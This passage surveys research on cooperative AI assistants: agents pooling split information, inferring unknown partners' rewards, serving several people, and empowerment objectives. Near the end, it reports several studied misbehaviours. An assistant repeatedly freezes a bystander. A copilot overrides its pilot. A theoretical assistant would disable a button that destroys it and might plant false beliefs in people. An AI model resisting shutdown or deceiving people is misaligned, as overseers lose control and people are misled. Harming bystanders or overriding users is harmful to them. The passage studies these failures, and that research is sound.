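Even if free communication solves the problem in theory, the partners still have to share the right information and combine it correctly. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 180 tasks. In 120 of them, two agents plan a menu, and each knows only part of what is in the kitchen or what the guests like. In the other 60, a leader and two workers divide jobs, and each knows only its own resources and part of the shared ones. The agents can talk for up to six rounds.

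The researchers compared three arrangements for the job tasks. In the first, the agents each had part of the information and discussed it. In the second, one agent had all the information and decided alone. In the third, every agent had all the information and they discussed it. Scores are percentages of the best possible reward, from runs without external tools.

| Model | Split information, discussion | Full information, alone | Full information, discussion |
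|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 41 | 55 |

The first and third columns differ only in who had the information, so the gap between them measures how much the agents' scores fell when they had to share it. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 34 points. The second and third columns show that discussion itself helped. Wang and colleagues found cases in which it gave the agents a chance to notice and correct errors. For GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, this benefit was large enough that agents with split information did at least as well as a single agent that had all of it.

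Agents sometimes failed badly at pooling information even when the decision was easy. On menus with numerical preferences, GPT-4.1-mini scored 95 with full information and 12 when two copies each had only part of it and had to combine what they knew. GPT-5.1 handled these menus well, but when the agents received partial descriptions of the guests' tastes in words, it scored 56 in discussion, compared with 91 when working alone.

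Agents didn't always make full use of good information either. When GPT-5.1 could use an optimisation program for the job tasks, the program's last solution was worth 97 on average, but the agents never adopted it exactly and scored 76.

These were models from 2025, and the researchers had turned off their internal reasoning. Every agent also worked with copies of itself, never with a person. Newer models can still make the same kind of mistake. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents that each had a partial map of a maze. They agreed on a first step and ended the conversation after four messages without combining their maps. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two Grok-3 agents exchanged coordinates but didn't establish which cells they meant.

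People have trouble pooling information too. According to *Consilience* (2026), a review of earlier experiments found that groups spend more time discussing what everyone already knows than what only one member knows. Groups are also less likely to find the right answer when the relevant facts are split between members. So an assistant can't rely on its user to volunteer a fact it is missing.

### Joining a team with an unknown goal

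An agent may have to help partners it has never met, without being able to talk to them or see the reward. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called STUN. Before its agents meet their real partners, STUN samples many possible reward functions and trains stand-in partners to pursue them. It also trains its agents to cooperate under any reward function they receive as input.

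When STUN is used with the real partners, it compares their behaviour with that of the stand-ins. It treats a reward function as more likely if stand-ins with similar rewards acted as the partners do in similar situations. STUN then gives its agents the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions, and the agents adjust without further training.

The average matters because the most likely reward function can be misleading. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the partners care only about survival and a 40 percent chance that they care only about damaging the enemy. An agent that acted on the most likely possibility would ignore damage, whereas the average gives damage a weight of 0.4. The assistant's best choice in the paperclips game similarly depended on the average estimate of θ. Zhang and colleagues prove that learning from an unbiased estimate of the reward leads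 to the best policy, but their argument that STUN's estimate is unbiased assumes unlimited data.

Tests of STUN used a predator-and-prey game and battles from the video game StarCraft. The StarCraft partners ranged from cautious ones, which valued their team's health, to aggressive ones, which valued damage to the enemy. On one map, STUN played with 11 kinds of partner and averaged a reward of 2.31, compared with 2.07 for agents with a fixed aggressive style and 1.80 for the best agents trained on many goals without inferring the current one. STUN was the best teammate for nine of the 11 partners, and an agent of the partner's own type was best for the other two.

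All of STUN's partners were programs, and none tried to teach it anything. STUN also needs to observe what its partners see and do. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) removed that requirement. Its agent sees only part of the world and never sees its teammates' actions or a reward. It infers the task from prior knowledge and the changes it can observe, as a helper might guess the dish from chopped spinach on the counter without having seen anyone cook. The agent could assist unknown teammates across 70 planning problems from 11 domains.

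## One assistant among several people

In the games described so far, the partners wanted the same result, even when each knew only part of what it required. But people who share an assistant often want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to this case. Each person has a private reward function, and the assistant tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards while learning the reward functions from people's behaviour.

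When several people share an assistant, each person maximises only her own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. In a game with one human, she benefits from making her goal clear because the assistant will pursue it. A shared assistant uses what it learns about each person to find a compromise, and she may get more by misleading it about her goal.

### Two flatmates and one dinner

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat and an assistant that cooks one dinner for both. Their payoffs below match an example in Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), a second paper with the same main title.

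| | Soup | Stew | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Stew has the highest sum, although it is nobody's favourite. Suppose the assistant accepts whatever payoffs a person's behaviour suggests, as long as they add up to 1. If Ana acts as though she cares only about soup, the assistant assigns her a payoff of 1 for soup and 0 for the other two dishes. The sums become 1 for soup, 0.4 for stew and 0.6 for salad, so the assistant makes soup.

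| Ana | Ben | Dinner | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | stew | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| exaggerates | honest | soup | 0.6 | 0 |
| honest | exaggerates | salad | 0 | 0.6 |
| exaggerates | exaggerates | soup or salad at random | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Two people who share an assistant each do better by exaggerating their preferences, whatever the other does. But if both exaggerate, both get less than if they had been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only because the assistant tries to serve them both.

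### Gibbard's theorem

A designer might look for a better rule than adding up the payoffs. Ideally, each person would have a strategy that is at least as good as any other whatever the rest do, so that nobody gains by studying the others and adjusting to them. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people may have any preferences and the rule leaves nothing to chance, the only rules that achieve this allow at most two outcomes or let one person decide everything. In 1978 he showed that allowing chance adds little, because such a rule must then be a random mixture of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose.

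For example, the assistant could toss a coin to decide whether to cook Ana's favourite or Ben's. Neither person could gain by misleading the assistant, but they would never get stew.

Known ways around the theorem include charging people for the effect they have on others and assuming that preferences follow a simple pattern. Fickinger and colleagues consider neither realistic for assistants that learn from everyday behaviour. One common learning method pools everyone's demonstrations and matches their average features. They prove that a computer can find the most effective misleading demonstration for this method in polynomial time, so people may not find it too hard to work out how to mislead the assistant. If Ben puts one spoonful of chilli in his food and Ana wants the assistant to use three, she should use five, because the average of one and five is three.

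A person's temptation to mislead the assistant about her preferences depends on who else is teaching it. Fickinger and colleagues simulated a person who valued the first two of three features in a grid. She did best by being honest when the other demonstrator valued only the first feature, but when the other valued only the third, she did better by taking a route she would not have chosen as the only demonstrator.

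One real example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

### Making it costly to mislead

The pranksters lost nothing by sending those messages. Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from choices that matter to the people who make them. In their model, each person maximises

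β · (reward from her own choices) + (reward from what the assistant does afterwards),

where β is the weight she gives to her own choices. (It is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann rule.) Suppose all payoffs are whole numbers no greater than M. A misleading choice then costs her at least β, and she can gain at most M from the assistant's response. If β is greater than M, nobody has a reason to mislead the assistant, whatever rule it uses. If payoffs can be fractions, β must be greater than M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and her next best.

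Suppose three flatmates each cook and eat a dish, and the assistant then makes the most popular one for everyone, choosing at random if there is a tie. Ana values soup at 0.5, stew at 0.4 and salad at 0.1. One of the other two cooks stew, and the other cooks salad.

| Ana cooks | Value of her own meal | Average value of the assistant's meal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
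| stew | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If she only had to name a dish, she would name stew, because that gives her 0.40 and naming soup gives her 0.33. When she also has to eat what she names, she does better naming soup, her true favourite. But if she valued soup at 0.46 and stew at 0.44, cooking stew would give her only 0.02 less than cooking soup, and she would still mislead the assistant. She would name soup only if her own meals counted more than five times as much as the assistant's. Across all possible payoffs that add up to 1, the extra meal reduces the share that gives someone a reason to mislead from one third to one ninth.

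A designer can raise β by letting people act for themselves for longer before the assistant takes over. If Ana's favourite is worth 0.6 to her and her second choice 0.4, a result in Fickinger and colleagues implies that once she cooks more than 30 meals herself, she never gains by cooking anything other than her favourite more than a tenth of the time. But she then does most of the cooking. In Fickinger and colleagues' grid simulation, people were better off being honest only when β was above about 100. This remedy works less well the more useful the assistant is, because people can then gain more by misleading it.

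Honesty also doesn't guarantee a good compromise. If Ana and Ben always cook their favourites, the assistant sees only soup and salad and never learns that they both like stew. Knowing a person's favourite is enough when the assistant serves only her, but with two people it may lose 0.2 at every dinner, however long it watches.

Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose an assistant that carries out each of a person's choices only once, so she moves on to her second choice, then her third, and reveals her whole ranking. The assistant then picks partly at random and partly by a score based on the rankings. This limits how far the result can fall short of the best total in the worst case. But in Ana and Ben's kitchen, the rule would choose stew only about 30 percent of the time, because a ranking doesn't show that stew is a close second for both.

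### Whose payoffs count, and how much

Adding up payoffs requires a common scale. Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's payoffs add up to 1. If dinner instead matters three times as much to Ana as to Ben, her payoffs become 1.8, 1.2 and 0, and soup has the highest sum. The assistant can't tell from watching Ana how much dinner matters to her, because under the Boltzmann model the same behaviour fits both a person who cares more and a person who chooses more carefully. The designer has to decide how to compare people's payoffs, and whether to maximise the sum or, for example, the payoff of the person who does worst.

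The designer also decides whose payoffs the assistant adds up, and a dinner guest left out of the sum has no influence on the menu. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), today's language-model agents typically serve a single user and treat other people's instructions as if they came from that user, with no built-in way to resolve conflicts between them. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes several recent papers on people who misreport their preferences to influence a shared model. Some of these papers design rules to encourage truthful reports. Adding more agents may not help, since *Worse Together* (2026) reports that performance breaks down in teams with several users and several agents.

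### Helping without inferring a goal

If the assistant never tries to infer goals, nobody can mislead it about them. *AvE*, whose assistant tries to increase a person's control over her surroundings, measures this control as empowerment:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s).

Here A is the sequence of her next T actions from state s, and S_T is the state they lead to. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the final state reveals about her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose those actions. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. If she can reach eight rooms, her empowerment is 3 bits. Unlocking a door to eight more raises it to 4 bits, but unlocking a second door to a room she can already reach adds nothing.

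The assistant's reward is the ordinary task reward, such as a penalty for collisions, plus a constant times the person's empowerment. In the first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. The table compares this assistant with ones that inferred the person's goal. The step counts are averages over successful attempts.

| Assistant | Success, person in a corner | Steps | Success, person in the centre | Steps |
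|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 2.6 |
| The same, but the true goal is missing | 92% | 4.5 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% | 4.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 5.2 | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals. Its failures began when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the assistant never moved it. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would have moved the block to give her more room.

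The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people each played with two AI copilots that could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. Both copilots earned a reward for successful landings. One also earned a bonus for empowerment, which the software approximated by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the final positions varied. This copilot mostly steadied the craft. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with it and 17 percent with the other, and they said it made the game easier.

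When the bonus was too large, however, the copilot ignored the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because a hovering lander can still go almost anywhere and a landed one can't. The pilot therefore couldn't use any of the options the copilot was preserving for her.

### From grids to a code editor

Finding the maximum in the formula is slow in complex settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead measures "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a person's current action and later states under her actual behavior. A neural network can estimate this from recorded play, and the method worked in the cooking game Overcooked. The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational person. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states.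 Real goals aren't spread this way, since people care whether a room is clean but hardly ever about where each speck of dust is.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. If a language model can easily predict what a programmer will type next, typing it herself gives her little influence over the finished program. The assistant should write that part and stop where she has a real decision to make. They trained it on the longest continuation of each program to which a language model assigned a high enough probability. In the user study, the threshold was one in 16 for the whole continuation.

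Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained model whose suggestions could be at most 20 tokens long. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and people accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the untrained model's. They also deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained assistant.

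People clearly liked an assistant that interrupted them less. The study is weaker evidence for empowerment, because a designer with no theory of control could have chosen the same rule of suggesting only what the model is confident about. The autocomplete assistant in the Minecraft experiments followed a similar rule and hardly reduced the builder's work. The coding tests also used only competition problems, which are short and self-contained.

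### Harm to bystanders

Each of these assistants served one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. In its 5 × 5 grids, the user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else, while boxes get in their way. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to help her reach her goal. The researchers estimated the bystander's effective empowerment three steps ahead and added it up over each episode. They counted him as disempowered if his total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that moved at random.

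The table shows how often this happened. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96 percent figure is the most alarming. This assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when he tried to move near the user. It could observe the user's goal, so the harm didn't come from inferring the wrong one. Yang and colleagues suggest it treated his movements as a nuisance. The other assistant may have had less reason to stop him because its estimate of empowerment already assumed he would move at random.

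The other figures are harder to interpret. The paper's definition of disempowerment includes any loss of empowerment, however small. If the rates are based on that definition unchanged, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would appear to disempower him in about half of the layouts by chance. Rates of 27 and 31 percent could then mean that the assistant usually helped him.

The individual cases are more convincing. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and, because it couldn't pull them back, stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a third, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because the user never needed that square. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed him by accident,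 though he was no worse off than he would have been with an assistant that did nothing.

The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment and tested it on 110 new layouts. The original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased his empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her goals less often. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and point out that nothing in the environment shows what the right weights are. With the bystander in the objective, the assistant serves him too, and the designer again has to decide how much each person counts.

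### Counting goals instead of states

Goal inference usually fails because the assistant is wrong about what the person wants. An assistant can measure empowerment perfectly and still fail the person, because empowerment includes control over things she doesn't care about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give an extreme example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The assistant can either give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful or let her reach any of her goals.

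With the board, she can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. That gives her 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant lets her pursue her goals instead, she can reach one of four goals at any of the three steps or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the board.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting goals instead. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate C(g), the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

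log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. A value of ζ above 1 favours goals she can reach reliably, and they suggest 2. If she can certainly reach any of four goals, she has 2 bits of power, and useless switches add nothing.

This measure also accounts for mistakes. Suppose she chooses from a menu by a Boltzmann rule with β = 2, and each option leads to a different goal. As the menu grows, she picks the wrong option more often. Her power is highest with about six options, so the assistant would offer about that many, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

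To account for several people, Heitzig and Potham use a total that gives much more weight to those with little power. At one setting, no gain to three others who began with the same amount of power, however large, justifies taking away one person's only choice between two goals. This would protect the bystander better than a simple sum, but it might also give people a new reason to mislead the assistant, since someone who seemed more helpless than she was could get more of its help.

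The measure requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, and empowerment was meant to avoid needing either. A long list does less harm here than in goal inference, because the assistant doesn't have to work out which goal a person has. Heitzig and Potham analysed only simple theoretical cases, and they acknowledge some unwelcome behaviour. Their assistant would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals.

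They also suggest a middle course, which is to weight each goal by the assistant's belief that the person has it. Suppose a helper can start making soup, which guarantees soup and rules out everything else, or set out ingredients that give the cook an 80 percent chance of making any of three dishes. Without these weights, and with ζ = 2, setting out ingredients scores 3 × 0.8² = 1.92 and making soup scores 1, so the helper will always set out ingredients, however clearly the cook shows that she wants soup. With the weights, setting out ingredients scores 0.64 and making soup scores the helper's belief that she wants it. The helper therefore keeps all three dishes possible until that belief passes 64 percent, and then starts the soup.
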